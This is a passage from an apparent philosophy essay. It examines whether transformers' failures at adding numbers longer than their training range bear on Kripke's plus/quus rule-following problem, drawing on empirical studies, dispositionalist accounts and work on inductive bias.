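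In another experiment, Barman and colleagues asked models for a general formula for each of 214 school word problems, then asked them to apply each formula to a new problem of the same form. Qwen3-32B found the correct formula for 191 problems and applied 181 of those formulas correctly to ordinary quantities. When the largest quantity in each problem had 13 digits, it applied only 90 correctly. The researchers take this as a sign that finding a rule and applying it reliably are separate abilities. But Qwen did hardly better on the large quantities when it solved the problems directly (45.3%) than when it used its own formulas (43.5%), so the difficulty may lie mostly in calculating with large numbers.

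The researchers also tested a simpler rule than addition, judging whether every number in a list is positive. They prompted Llama-3.1-70B to assume that the answer is yes, scan from the left, and switch to no at the first counterexample. This improved its answers for short and medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. They then trained small transformers from scratch on lists of up to 40 numbers and tested them on lists of up to 100. Some were trained to give only the verdict, and others to write out the intermediate states as well: the verdict so far, the next number, and the updated verdict. With training on intermediate states, accuracy held up further past the training lengths, but it still collapsed.

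For this experiment they compared ordinary attention with a replacement that Naim, Bhar and colleagues introduced in *SSA* (2025), which is meant to stop one large value from taking nearly all of a network's attention. Their results on the same kind of task suggest that length is not the only boundary at which a network can depart from the rule. Their small networks handled lists much longer than those in training, but a single unusually large number, such as 70, could make them wrongly classify a list as all positive. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B handled large numbers but not longer lists.

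### Does a cliff mean that the rule is missing?

Much of this case depends on the premise that a system with the rule for addition would get worse gradually as the numbers got longer. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display is a counterexample. Its circuits carry out an ordinary procedure for addition, yet it adds correctly only until the answer no longer fits, and then it fails completely. Position vectors that training has never adjusted could cause a similarly abrupt failure in a transformer.

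Large commercial models give another reason for doubt. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, asked several of them to add numbers of increasing length without any tools. Accuracy fell to one half at about 344 digits for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 244 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 73 for Grok 4. In each case it stayed high and then fell faster than independent slips would allow. The same thing happened when the models only had to replace each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, a task with no carries. The researchers fitted the accuracy at length N with this formula:

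accuracy = exp(−β × N × α^(N−1))

Here β is the error rate for a single step, and α measures how much the error rate grows as the task gets longer. If α is 1, errors are independent and accuracy declines smoothly. The fitted values of α were only slightly above 1 (1.003 to 1.10), but that is enough to make accuracy drop sharply over many steps. Hou and colleagues do not settle the mechanism, but such a drop need not mean that a model has learned a different rule. Raju and Netrapalli derive a similar drop from accumulating inaccuracies.

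The finding by Bie and colleagues that carry slips in commercial models are largely independent does not rule out a slip rate that rises with length. They checked for independence in sums that all had the same number of borderline columns, and so were of similar length, which means their test would not have shown such a rise.

As numbers get longer, accuracy falls much more gradually in commercial models than in the fine-tuned ones. In every task that Hou and colleagues tried, the fall from 80% to 20% accuracy was spread over a range of lengths at least 0.6 times the length at which accuracy was 50%. For addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, that range is at least 200 digits. Lucie, by contrast, averaged 98.6% on numbers of up to 30 digits and 13.6% on numbers of 31 and 32 digits. The best evidence for Barman and colleagues is therefore a steep fall right at the edge of the training range, which errors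 that build up over a long answer would not explain. Such a fall shows that the network's behaviour depends on the lengths it was trained on, though the fault may still lie in how it reads the numbers.

The choice of models also limits how widely the conclusion applies. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the largest model in the fine-tuning experiments has seven billion weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is no longer a leading model, gets about half of its sums right when the numbers are ten times as long as any that Lucie could add.

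### What else could make plus the right continuation

Even a perfect score on long numbers would not satisfy Kripke's sceptic, so Barman and colleagues consider what else might fix the rule. One candidate is the disposition that training produces. A trained network assigns probabilities to answers even for sums nobody has tried, and in that sense its disposition covers more than the finite set of sums it has already done. Barman and colleagues reply by asking how anyone knows that the disposition is for plus and not for quus. They add that we have no right to assume sums outside the training range follow the same patterns as those inside it.

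This objection is weaker than Kripke's own, which applies even if we know all of the adder's dispositions. We can often discover a network's dispositions by running it. Xu and colleagues did so and found a disposition to drop the leading digits. Whether that disposition would make the shortened answers correct by the network's own standard is part of the general debate on dispositions.

Inductive bias is another candidate. Transformers can in principle compute anything a computer can, so an engineer could build in a preference for plus. Barman and colleagues answer that this would only put a known rule into the network, without giving it a general ability to follow rules or showing that it could learn new ones. Their answer is persuasive about devices such as column labels, which people choose because they already know how addition works, but less persuasive about the preferences a network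 has before anyone adapts it to arithmetic.

A more technical proposal appeals to learning in the limit, where a learner revises its guess as more data arrive and succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on the right one. For example, it can learn whether every number in an endless list is positive by guessing yes and switching permanently to no at the first counterexample. Perhaps a learner could arrive at plus in a similar way, discarding each quus-like rival when a longer sum refutes it. Barman and colleagues object that this method assumes that words keep the same meaning as the domain grows, which the sceptic disputes. A longer sum can refute quus only if it comes with the correct answer, and the sceptic is asking what makes an answer correct.

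Barman and colleagues support the objection with a formal result based on *Limits for Learning with Language Models* (Asher, Bhar and colleagues, 2023), which proves that under certain assumptions a language model cannot learn the meaning of "every" for an infinite domain. One of the paper's proofs assumes a learner that begins with no preference among hypotheses. After it has learned to judge lists of n objects, it can extend its judgements to lists with m more objects in many ways that fit the training data equally well. The probability it gives to the right extension shrinks in proportion to 1/2^m. Barman and colleagues similarly assume that outside the training range a model treats rival continuations as about equally probable.

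The theorem concerns a learner with no bias about unseen cases, but trained networks do have biases. The networks of Shintani and of Xu and colleagues fail because they are strongly biased toward a particular kind of wrong answer.

Kripke's own solution is that an answer is correct if it survives the community's practice of correction. Barman and colleagues see an important difference between people and models here. Other speakers keep correcting a person, whereas a model under test is only checked against a benchmark, a fixed record of judgements about particular cases. The contrast is less sharp during training, when the program corrects the network after every batch, and developers can always train it further. Barman and colleagues also point out that a practice can settle which answers are correct without explaining what ability produces them.

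*Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper on language models and Wittgenstein's later philosophy, takes the stricter position that a machine can match the patterns of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means taking part in a practice in which other people can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. If so, a network outside any such practice follows neither the rule for plus nor the rule for quus, whether or not it adds longer numbers correctly. Barman and colleagues must instead assume that how a system continues from its past cases is evidence of which rule it has learned.

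## The view that they show faulty induction and leave Kripke's problem untouched

In Kripke's story, the adder answers 125, and the sceptic tells her that she should have said 5. A failing network instead gives the quus-like answer, and its users say that it should have given the sum. This reversal suggests that Barman and colleagues have combined two problems that are better kept separate. One is about induction, the step from observed cases to new ones. A learner sees a finite number of sums and guesses wrongly about the rest. The other is Kripke's problem, which arises for a person who has made no mistakes.

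### What the sceptic already grants

Miller (2024), in *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, defends the standard interpretation by citing Kripke's remark that the challenge is "not really an epistemological one". The sceptic holds that not even an omniscient God could tell whether the adder meant plus or quus, because there is no fact to know. Miller therefore restates the argument without mentioning knowledge: if the adder means addition, some fact about her mental life, dispositions or social history makes it so; no such fact does, so she does not mean addition.

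This argument doesn't depend on how she will answer the next sum. The sceptic can allow that she would say 125 and go on giving correct answers for the rest of her life. Whether a network adds four-digit numbers is a different kind of question, and one sum can be strong evidence about it. A network trained by Xu and colleagues gave 1,054 for 1,349 + 2,705, which showed that it did not add four-digit numbers. Even if it had got that sum and every longer one right, someone could still ask Kripke's question of what made it true that the network's "+" stood for plus.

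The same two questions arise for colour words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "grue", which applies to things that are green before some time t and blue afterwards. Before t, a person can ask whether emeralds will stay green, and she can find out by waiting and looking, just as one can find out how a network adds longer numbers by testing it on them. She can also ask whether she has meant green or grue by the word "green", but looking at emeralds won't answer that.

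The two problems also differ in whether appealing to simplicity helps. Someone guessing which function a network has learned can reasonably favour the simpler hypothesis, but this does not answer Kripke's sceptic, who denies that there is any fact for that hypothesis to be right about. Reiland (2024), in *Rule‐Following II*, accordingly classes the appeal to simplicity that Kripke discusses as an epistemological thesis.

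Barman and colleagues agree that Kripke's argument differs from David Hume's older doubt about induction. But they also write that a model without the rule will collapse on longer inputs "as the plus/quus problem predicts". Kripke's problem does not support this prediction, because it does not make any of the functions that fit the past sums more probable than the others. Predicting a collapse requires a further claim about how transformers extend their training data.

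Ginsborg's rival interpretation brings the problems somewhat closer together. As Miller sets it out, the sceptic's argument includes a doubt modelled on Descartes's doubt about whether he is dreaming. If the adder cannot know that she meant plus, she cannot know that she ought to say 125, and someone who does not know how she ought to use a sign means nothing by it. On this reading, knowledge is essential to the argument. But the adder's doubt is about what she herself should say, whereas a researcher's doubt about a network is about what it will say.

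The separation has a limit, because what someone does can count against a claim about what she means. Miller borrows a comparison with courage from the philosopher Crispin Wright. If a soldier runs away at the first sight of the enemy, without special explanation, we withdraw the claim that he was brave. Likewise, if someone begins confidently answering 5 once the numbers pass a threshold, we withdraw the claim that she meant addition. A failure on longer numbers can therefore be a good reason to deny that a network learned plus, though it does not show what having learned plus would have consisted in.

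### Trusting a machine that has always been right

In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, Tanswell and Berg (2025) consider only the question of knowledge, asking whether a proof written by a language model could justify a theorem in the way mathematicians expect. They suppose that models have become extremely reliable, perhaps scoring 100% on every test. Since the models learned from finitely many examples, they may still have picked up a concept that differs from ours in some case nobody has checked. To illustrate this, Tanswell and Berg move the boundary of quus to a number larger than any total people have used so far.

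The deviation could depend on context rather than on the size of the numbers. For example, a model might treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on the 1,389th line of a proof, where it gives 5. Testing 2 + 2 elsewhere would not reveal this.

Tanswell and Berg call their argument an epistemological analogue of Kripke's paradox. They assume that language models do not follow rules at all, and need only the weaker idea that outputs can accord with a rule. Suppose a random number generator produces 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14. The sequence accords with the rule "add 2", but the generator was not following that rule and may produce anything next. In the same sense, a model's correct sums accord with plus and with many quus-like functions. We can therefore ask which function a network's outputs will continue to match, but the question of which function it means does not arise.

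They conclude that a good record can give only probabilistic confidence. They compare it to the Miller–Rabin test, which can show that a number is almost certainly prime without proving it. This comparison overstates how much confidence a network's record supports. Mathematicians can prove a limit on how often the primality test errs for any number, but a network's score on shorter sums doesn't establish such a limit for longer ones.

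One objection is that nobody can rule out a deviant concept in a human colleague either. Tanswell and Berg reply that their argument is targeted rather than sceptical. A sceptical argument moves from the bare possibility of error to the conclusion that we know nothing in some area, while a targeted argument gives a particular reason to expect error in a particular source. Their reason is that the way language models work and our experience with them both suggest that deviant concepts could really occur. Early models, for example, could reliably prove that the square root of 2 is irrational but often failed with the square root of 3. People share a similar biology and culture, and we know from long experience that such deviance is rare among them and easily corrected.

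This answer is hard to reconcile with the claim that the argument holds however reliable the models become. A targeted argument needs evidence that something is wrong, and much of their evidence comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they acknowledge newer models have surpassed. If a model had passed every test, its predecessors' odd mistakes would be weak evidence against it, and the argument would rest mostly on the model's being unlike us.

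The argument also leaves open ways to check a model's answers without relying on its record. A calculator can check single sums, and a proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language, can check proofs. Tanswell and Berg object that if a model translates an ordinary proof into that language, the translation may involve a deviant concept. But if people have stated the theorem in the formal language themselves, the checker will reject any step that does not follow, whatever concept produced it.

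### Would human text or agreement among models be enough?

People's shared experience is also finite. Nobody has compared answers to sums with totals larger than any used so far, so we also rely on induction when we trust other people's answers to those sums. Tanswell and Berg can accept this, since they claim only that the evidence is better for people. That raises the question of whether the evidence for a model could become as good.

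A language model has no human biology, but it gets much of human culture from its training text. The evidence from Barman and colleagues suggests that this is not enough by itself to make it extend addition as people do. Their models had all learned from general text before fine-tuning, and those that added well inside the training range still failed on most sums just beyond it. So a model trained on human text can still have its accuracy drop sharply at a boundary that no person would recognise. The text may still have taught the models something about long sums, because fine-tuning may have displaced some of what they had learned from it.

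Larger models make errors that look more human. Those that Bie and colleagues found in commercial models included missed carries and misaligned columns, which look like slips in the ordinary column method. They therefore meet a condition that Kripke, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets for saying that someone means addition. The person's wrong answers should not often be bizarre, like 5 for 68 + 57, but should "agree with ours in procedure".

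Models can also give the same answers as people while following a different procedure. Barman and colleagues gave models 500 yes-or-no geometry problems, such as whether three points lie on a line. Each prompt stated the criterion to apply, and the models had to show their working. The correct answer was yes for half of the problems, so guessing would get about half of them right. OLMo-2-32B reached the right answer by sound working in only 17.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-70B in 69.0%. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B gave sound working for nearly all of their correct answers. So for some models, giving the same answer as people was poor evidence that they had applied the same criterion.

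Agreement among models offers even less assurance. When Xu and colleagues used larger networks or more training sums, the networks still dropped the leading digits. Comparing their answers would show near-perfect agreement that 1,349 + 2,705 is 1,054. Learners with similar designs and data tend to make the same errors, so their agreement is not independent evidence that an answer is right.

Human agreement may also reflect a shared bias, but on the solution Kripke offers, it entitles people to say that someone means plus. Agreement among networks could at most show that they share a concept. We would still have to compare their answers with our own to find out whether that concept is ours.

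### Whose standard makes an answer wrong?

The network's answer of 1,054 is certainly not the sum of 1,349 and 2,705. But calling it an error implies that the network was supposed to give the sum, and that claim needs some further basis.

Kripke discussed machines in a 1984 lecture against functionalism, the view that mental states are like the states of a running program. In *Kripke on Functionalism*, Burgess (2016) reconstructs the lecture from a transcript and illustrates its argument with "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers below some enormous N and 0 otherwise. N is greater than the number of particles in the visible universe, so nobody will ever see a machine multiply where it should have nultiplied. Kripke rejects the reply that the machine multiplies because it would always give the product if it never malfunctioned. He argues that malfunctioning is not a physical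 property of the machine. A machine malfunctions only in relation to a program it is supposed to carry out, so the same physical events may count as a malfunction under one program but not under another.

Xu and colleagues' network is a real example. If its task was to add only the last three digits of each number, it made no errors on the 100 million pairs of numbers below 10,000, but if its task was to add the full numbers, it was wrong on the 99 million pairs in which at least one number was 1,000 or more.

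We seldom notice that malfunction is relative in this way because we know what people built a machine to do. If an object had fallen from the sky, Burgess explains, we would have no designer's intention to appeal to. A trained network falls between these two cases. Its makers wanted it to add, so by their standard 1,054 is an error, but they did not write an addition program for it to carry out. Their intentions determine which outputs are acceptable without identifying a procedure inside the network that went wrong.

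Even a written design may differ from what users expect. Tanswell and Berg report that Google's calculator gave 0 for 999,999,999,999,999 minus 999,999,999,999,998, and they attribute this to floating-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with limited precision. If they are right, the calculator worked as designed but still gave the wrong answer to anyone who wanted the difference.

A standard that belongs to the network itself is much harder to find. The training penalty is one candidate, but it applies only to the training strings, not to longer sums. Another is the network's history. Reiland describes a proposal by the philosopher Tyler Burge that our minds represent ordinary properties rather than quus-like ones because evolution selected them to do so. Training also selects, in a sense, but it would have rewarded the function that drops leading digits as much as plus. If the network's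 dispositions set the standard instead, its systematic mistakes would count as correct, which is the error problem.

Some philosophers would say that the network has no standard of its own. On the view that Reiland defends, what a word means must guide a speaker and make her use of it rational from her own point of view. Ginsborg asks for less. To explain what separates people who use words with understanding from automata, she adds to a person's dispositions a basic sense that this is the appropriate way to go on. Nothing in the experiments suggests that a small adding network has either. If it has neither, then in giving 1,054 it neither broke a rule of its own nor followed a quus-like one. Reiland treats what a mental state represents as a separate question that does not require guidance, so it could still make sense to ask whether some state inside a network represents a sum.

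The sceptic can also challenge the users' standard. *A Sceptical Paradox for Computational Artefacts* argues that if no mental state can fix what someone means, then designers' intentions cannot fix what function a machine is for. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* argues that the usual view of how physical systems compute functions escapes Kripke's criticisms and is not circular. If that reply succeeds, we can say which function a network computes. But to call its answer an error, we must also say which function it was supposed to compute, and that depends on what people mean by "+", which is Kripke's original question.

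### A wild hypothesis becomes an ordinary one

Those who see real quus cases can reply that the failures make the sceptic's hypothesis more plausible. Kripke called it "absolutely wild", and nobody seriously tests whether a person has been quadding rather than adding. But hypotheses of the same form have turned out to be true of networks many times, so quus can no longer be dismissed on the grounds that no actual learner would settle on such a function. The failures also give Tanswell and Berg better evidence than they offer themselves, since dropping the leading digits is a definite alternative to addition and not just an odd mistake.

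The reply adds nothing to Kripke's argument, which requires only that the adder could have meant quus. Evidence that this is more likely for some other kind of learner does not help the sceptic show that there is no fact about what she meant. Discovering that a network drops leading digits does not leave us in the sceptic's position either, because the researchers found this out by running the network.

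Kripke's question still arises when someone tries to interpret the discovery. The answer 1,054 could mean that the network correctly computes a function of the last three digits, or that it is adding and makes a systematic mistake with longer numbers. Both hypotheses predict the same outputs, so testing more sums of the same kind will not show which is right.

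## The view that the network has the rule but cannot carry it out

People get long sums wrong too. Someone who gets each column right 99.9% of the time, with independent slips, will get only about 37% of thousand-column sums entirely right. At one column a second, a sum with a trillion columns would take her more than 30,000 years. We still say that she means addition by "+" and knows the rule, but that inattention or a short life keeps her from applying it. Perhaps a network that answers 1,054 for 1,349 + 2,705 is also adding, but something keeps it from applying the rule correctly.

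Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the ability a system has, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a model can score well without the competence by exploiting surface regularities, or have the competence and score badly because of auxiliary factors, which are unrelated to the ability under test.

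### What could get in a network's way

One such factor is the position signal. With the simplest encoding, a longer sum puts digits in places whose vectors training never adjusted, so the network receives those digits mixed with arbitrary numbers, like a person reading a sum from a smudged page. Shintani's padded strings are the best evidence that layout alone can ruin accuracy, because the networks failed on them even though the numbers to be added were the same.

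A second factor is the context, the limited number of tokens that a transformer can take in at once. If every digit is a token, adding two n-digit numbers takes up to 3n + 3 tokens: n for each number, n + 1 for the answer, and two for the plus and equals signs. A context of 1,000 tokens therefore fits 332-digit numbers but not 333-digit ones. Every network with fixed weights and a finite context fails to compute plus for long enough numbers, even if it carries out the column method perfectly until then. The accuracy of such a perfect network would drop from 100% to zero at a single length, as a pocket calculator's does when the numbers no longer fit on its display.

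The third factor is slips, such as the scattered carry mistakes that Bie and colleagues found in Claude Opus 4.1. It is natural to say that the model was adding and sometimes slipped.

### Too many errors to be slips

The slip hypothesis makes numerical predictions, so we can test it on a cliff. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the models that Barman and colleagues fine-tuned on numbers of up to 15 digits, got 94.4% of sums right inside that range. Suppose that it got 94.4% of 15-digit sums right and that all its errors were independent slips. If q is the chance of getting a digit right, then:

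q^15 = 0.944, so q ≈ 0.996

q^17 ≈ 0.94

About 94% of 17-digit sums should therefore come out right. The measured figure for 16- and 17-digit numbers was 0.1%.

The calculation slightly overestimates the model's expected accuracy, because 94.4% is an average over numbers of up to 15 digits, and shorter sums have fewer steps that can go wrong. If the lengths were evenly spread, the predicted accuracy for 17 digits would fall to about 88%, still almost 900 times the measured accuracy.

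For slips alone to bring Llama's accuracy on 17-digit sums down to 0.1%, the model would have to get each digit wrong about a third of the time, even though it got fewer than one in a hundred wrong at 15 digits. Letting the slip rate rise with length doesn't help much. In the formula that Hou and colleagues fitted to commercial models, the rate grows by a factor α with each added digit, and α was never above 1.10, whereas Llama would need an α of about 10.

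So slips do not explain this sudden drop in accuracy. A failure to read the input properly might, because misreading can spoil every answer at once. But this explanation supports the view less than slips would have. A model that slips on 2% of long sums still adds the other 98% correctly, whereas the answers of a model that cannot read 16-digit numbers are no evidence of how it would add them if it could read them.

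### Sums too long for anyone

Philosophers have argued about similar obstacles since Kripke rejected the idea that dispositions fix meaning. On the simplest version of that idea, a person means addition by "+" if she is disposed to answer with the sum. Her dispositions can go beyond her past answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), nothing about an object's actual behaviour seems necessary for it to have the dispositions it has. A glass that nobody ever strikes is still fragile, and someone who has never met 68 + 57 may still be disposed to answer 125.

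Kripke's first objection is now known as the finitude problem. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quus to agree with plus on every sum she is disposed to answer and to give 5 for the rest. Her dispositions then fit both functions, as her past answers fitted both plus and the original quus. Similarly, if a network has room for numbers of up to 332 digits, everything it can do fits both plus and a function that agrees with plus up to that length and gives 5 for longer numbers.

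Simon Blackburn replied in 1984 that ordinary dispositions also cover cases that could never happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rule-following describes his example of a glass that would break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, Blackburn suggests, the right answer to an impossibly long sum is the one a person would reach by repeating, enough times, the procedures she is disposed to use.

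Paul Boghossian objects that the two cases differ. The glass on Alpha Centauri is the same glass, with the same physical structure, but a person who could add impossibly long numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. What she would do with such a brain reveals little about her present dispositions. She could also use it to beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean she now has the potential to become world champion. According to the encyclopedia, Blackburn is also not entitled to talk of people using procedures, because using a procedure is already a case of following a rule.

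The force of Boghossian's objection depends on the network's design. Some position encodings use a fixed formula to calculate the signal for any place, so the same weights define an output for a string of any length. Running such a network on a computer with more memory is like taking the glass to Alpha Centauri. Other networks learn a separate vector for each place, so one with a context of 1,000 tokens has no vector for place 1,001. Someone would have to add one, and different choices could make the enlarged network compute different functions. Even with a fixed formula, the extended disposition might not be a disposition to add, and we would have to run the network to find out.

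Jared Warren (2020) tries to avoid imaginary brains. *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (Guardo 2021) explains Warren's proposal with the column method. A person who can't answer 1,091 + 2,906 at once may still be able to work through the columns to 3,997. Someone so slow that she would die at the fourteenth column of a fifteen-digit sum still has the disposition to do each step, such as adding 1 and 3 and writing the result. Warren says that she therefore has a composite disposition to give the sum, made up of these actual dispositions. Guardo finds this promising as an answer to the finitude problem, but doubts that a composite disposition is a disposition at all. He compares having the component dispositions to owning the bricks for a house without owning the house.

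Warren's proposal gives a useful test for networks because it applies to the individual steps of addition rather than to whole sums. A network that performs the same 200-case step in every column, and fails only when its context is full, has every step it needs for longer sums. The networks of Xu and colleagues do not, because they never add the thousands digits.

Jackman, in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, also looks for dispositions that don't require doing a whole calculation. A person asked to add 1 to an impossibly long number ending in 7 can change the 7 to an 8 and stop, without reading the other digits. If she is shown two impossibly long numbers with 5 given as their sum, she will say there has been a mistake. These dispositions count against the redefined quus, and they don't require a bigger brain. Jackman admits that other rivals are harder to exclude, such as a function whose answers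 to impossibly long sums are wrong by a single digit.

Xu and colleagues' network also ignores the digits on the left, but it drops them from the answer, giving 568 for 4,567 + 1. A person who doesn't look at the leading digits still copies them into the answer and gets 4,568.

In *Semantic Dispositionalism without Exceptions*, Arvid Båve instead argues that a dispositional account should not require speakers to be disposed to give the sum of every pair of numbers. He thinks a weaker requirement can handle all the psychological exceptions. A network that fails because its context runs out would still meet any such requirement, but one that gets four-digit sums wrong with plenty of context left would meet only a very lax one.

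### Smith and the missing carries

Most of the failures in the experiments happen well inside the context, so the network does have a disposition for the longer sum, which is to give the wrong answer. This is a case of Kripke's second objection, the error problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Smith, who systematically forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. If Smith's dispositions settle what he means, he means a function like addition without the carrying, and 28 is correct, even though we want to say that he is adding badly.

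Real pupils make errors of this kind. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton argued that many wrong answers in school arithmetic come from following a faulty procedure accurately, and they called the faults "bugs". In one of their examples, a pupil gives 1,345 for 328 + 917 and 1,141 for 989 + 52, but correctly gives 229 for 216 + 13. The pupil never resets the carry to zero. In the first sum, the pupil carries 1 from the units and correctly adds it to the tens, but then adds it again to the hundreds, which makes the answer 100 too large. In the second sum, the units and the tens each produce a carry, so the pupil adds 2 to the hundreds instead of 1. The faulty procedure predicts all three answers, including the correct one, whereas careless slips would not keep producing exactly these digits.

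The comparison with people supports this view in some cases and counts against it in others. The scattered carry mistakes of Claude Opus 4.1 look like human slips, but the dropped digits in Xu and colleagues' networks look like a bug. A person with a bug successfully carries out the wrong procedure, rather than failing to carry out the right one.

Yet a teacher would still say that this pupil is trying to add. Jackman offers a way to explain why. He holds that all of a person's dispositions together determine what she means, and that an answer is a mistake if it conflicts with more firmly entrenched dispositions. If Smith counts out 19 marbles and 19 more, he will find 38, and he will probably then give up his answer of 28. A small network trained only on sums cannot count marbles or reconsider, so nothing else it does conflicts with its answer of 1,054. A large language model can explain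 carrying, check a sum by another method and sometimes correct itself, so it is a better candidate for a system that means plus but gets some sums wrong.

### Normal conditions

Warren answers the error problem by holding that only some of a person's dispositions to answer sums determine what she means. She means addition if, in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, she is stably disposed to answer with the sum. A situation is normal when nothing inside or outside her is interfering with her general cognitive functioning, which excludes drunkenness and exhaustion. A disposition is stable if the share of wrong answers approaches zero as she makes more attempts. Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, quotes Warren's example of a man who forgets to carry the 1 in the seventeenth step of a sum. The man has made a mistake in adding, rather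 than correctly computing a quum, because he is stably disposed to carry at that step in normal situations.

This works well for an occasional slip. It helps much less with Smith if he drops his carries on every attempt while sober and rested.

Critics doubt that Warren can say what counts as normal without assuming what he wants to prove. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, normal conditions would have to guarantee that a person who answers with the sum is answering correctly. They would therefore have to rule out the infinitely many other functions she might have meant, and it is hard to see how a description that never mentions meaning could do that. Berg raises a related worry about what counts as "interference". A person answers differently with and without oxygen, but we do not say that oxygen interferes with her adding. Warren appeals to the conditions in which human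 cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed. Berg is not sure that this is persuasive, and thinks Warren does more damage to his view when he later allows that some "rogue interfering factors may have slipped through the net", so that a person can make errors even in normal situations. Berg asks what standard could make any of those answers an error if the person's dispositions in normal situations define what she means.

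Berg also argues that stability does not exclude some strange rivals to plus. Suppose a person always answers with the sum, and the sceptic says that she means a function that requires the quum on every prime-numbered attempt. Her answers on those attempts would then be wrong. But primes become rarer, from 25 of the first 100 attempts to about 8% of the first million, so the share of wrong answers tends towards zero, and both the rival and plus pass Warren's test.

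Guardo has a more general objection, which he calls the Privilege Argument. People are disposed to give some answers when sober and others when drunk. Guardo asks why the sober dispositions should determine what "+" means and the drunk ones should not, even if the sober ones match addition perfectly. It is circular to reply that the sober answers are right, since which answers are right depends on what "+" means. Guardo accepts that other theories also single out certain facts, as neuroscientists do when they locate general knowledge in the neocortex. But the proponents of those theories give reasons for the choice, and he thinks that defenders of dispositions have not.

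These conditions are even more awkward to apply to a network. Stability does little to distinguish a random-looking slip from a correct sum, because a network that always writes the most probable character repeats either one every time it is given the same problem.

A network's dispositions in normal conditions do not favour plus, whether those conditions include only sums in its training range or longer sums too. The training range is the nearest thing to the conditions in which the network's mechanisms developed. If only sums in that range are normal, the wrong answers on longer numbers do not count against plus. But the right answers within the range fit the function that drops leading digits equally well, so they do not settle which function the network computes. If longer sums are also normal, the network's stable answers to them favour the function that drops digits.

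### Which standard a machine can supply

Engineers routinely distinguish working machines from broken ones, but Kripke argues that a machine malfunctions only relative to a program it is supposed to carry out. Saying what interferes with a machine therefore depends on which program that is. He also points out that a physical machine is finite and accepts only numbers up to some size, so its behaviour fits many functions that differ beyond that size. An abstract program has no such limit, but the sceptic will ask what makes this machine an embodiment of that program rather than another.

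A trained network's weights and design provide one exact standard, since they determine the output for every string that fits in the context. If a faulty memory chip changes a weight and the answer changes with it, engineers can discover the fault by running a clean copy on another computer. By this standard, 1,054 is not a malfunction, because every clean copy gives the same answer. A large model's slips are usually not malfunctions either, because they also come from the weights and not from broken hardware. Anyone who calls these answers failures to carry out a rule needs another standard, and whether that standard is plus is the point in dispute.

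### Naming the obstacle

The view must therefore identify the interfering condition without first assuming that the network means plus. It is not enough to say that the number is too long for the network to add properly, because someone who thought that the network meant quus could just as well say that small numbers prevent it from quadding properly.

"The context is full" is a better description, because anyone can count the tokens without knowing what the network is for. "Training never adjusted the vectors for these digits' positions" is also better, because anyone can check it against the training strings. Slips qualify if researchers can trace them to something measurable, such as the small inaccuracies in attention that Raju and Netrapalli propose. Each description also predicts where failures should occur, so it can turn out to be wrong.

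The view must identify the condition that stops the network from carrying out the rule, and removing that condition should bring back correct sums without teaching the network anything about addition. Further training on longer sums can't show this, because it adjusts the neglected position vectors but also supplies the answers. A network that then succeeds may have learned the rule only during the extra training. Changing the position signal alone would be a better test, provided that the new signal did not contain information about how to add.

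The view is weakest for the network that answers 1,054 for 1,349 + 2,705. Because of the padding, training had adjusted the vector for every place, and the longer sums fitted easily into the context. Slips can't explain the network's answers, since a short formula predicts them all. The only possible obstacle left is the nonzero thousands digit itself, but calling it an obstacle to adding assumes that the network was adding.

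## The view that the learner's built-in preferences decide which function is learned

The network that answers 1,054 for 1,349 + 2,705 was trained without any nonzero thousands digits, so nothing in its data showed how to treat them. Every finite training set leaves gaps like this. Suppose a network trains on all pairs of numbers below 100, and consider only how it might extend the training sums to pairs below 1,000. If each of the 990,000 new pairs can have any answer from 0 to 9,999, then 10,000^990,000 functions, including plus, fit the training sums perfectly. Since the data fit all of these functions equally well, the choice must come from the learner's inductive bias. On this view, people face the same gap but have a bias towards plus, and a network's failures on longer numbers show that it has a bias towards some other function.

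The failures are too regular to be arbitrary guesses, since Xu and colleagues' larger networks dropped the leading digits too. A different task shows a bias working in the opposite direction. In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer to judge whether all of 20 bits were 1. The last five bits were always 1 in training, so a network could have ignored them, just as Xu and colleagues' networks ignored a thousands digit that was always 0. But when they put a 0 among the last five bits, the transformer answered correctly 100% of the time. They explain that attention can search the whole string for a 0 in one operation, and that skipping five places would add a complication. They also report that multilayer perceptrons, simpler networks without attention, do not extend the same data in this way. Since the examples are the same,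 the difference must come from the learners.

Zhou and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that untrained position vectors fully explain the failure. They moved their training examples to random positions in the context, so that training adjusted the vector for every position. On addition in its ordinary format, the 20 networks trained at each length still got about 0% of longer sums right.

### Short programs for a transformer

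Saying that a network prefers the function it learned explains nothing unless we can predict which functions it will prefer. Zhou and colleagues propose using the length of a program for the function in RASP-L as the measure. RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer.

A RASP-L program can change each token separately. It can also move information between tokens with a step that imitates attention: each position selects earlier positions that meet some condition and collects their values. The program has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and each line of the program takes up at most one layer. It can compare two positions or step from one to the next, but no other arithmetic on positions is allowed, because Zhou and colleagues found that transformers rarely learn such arithmetic in a form that works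 at new lengths.

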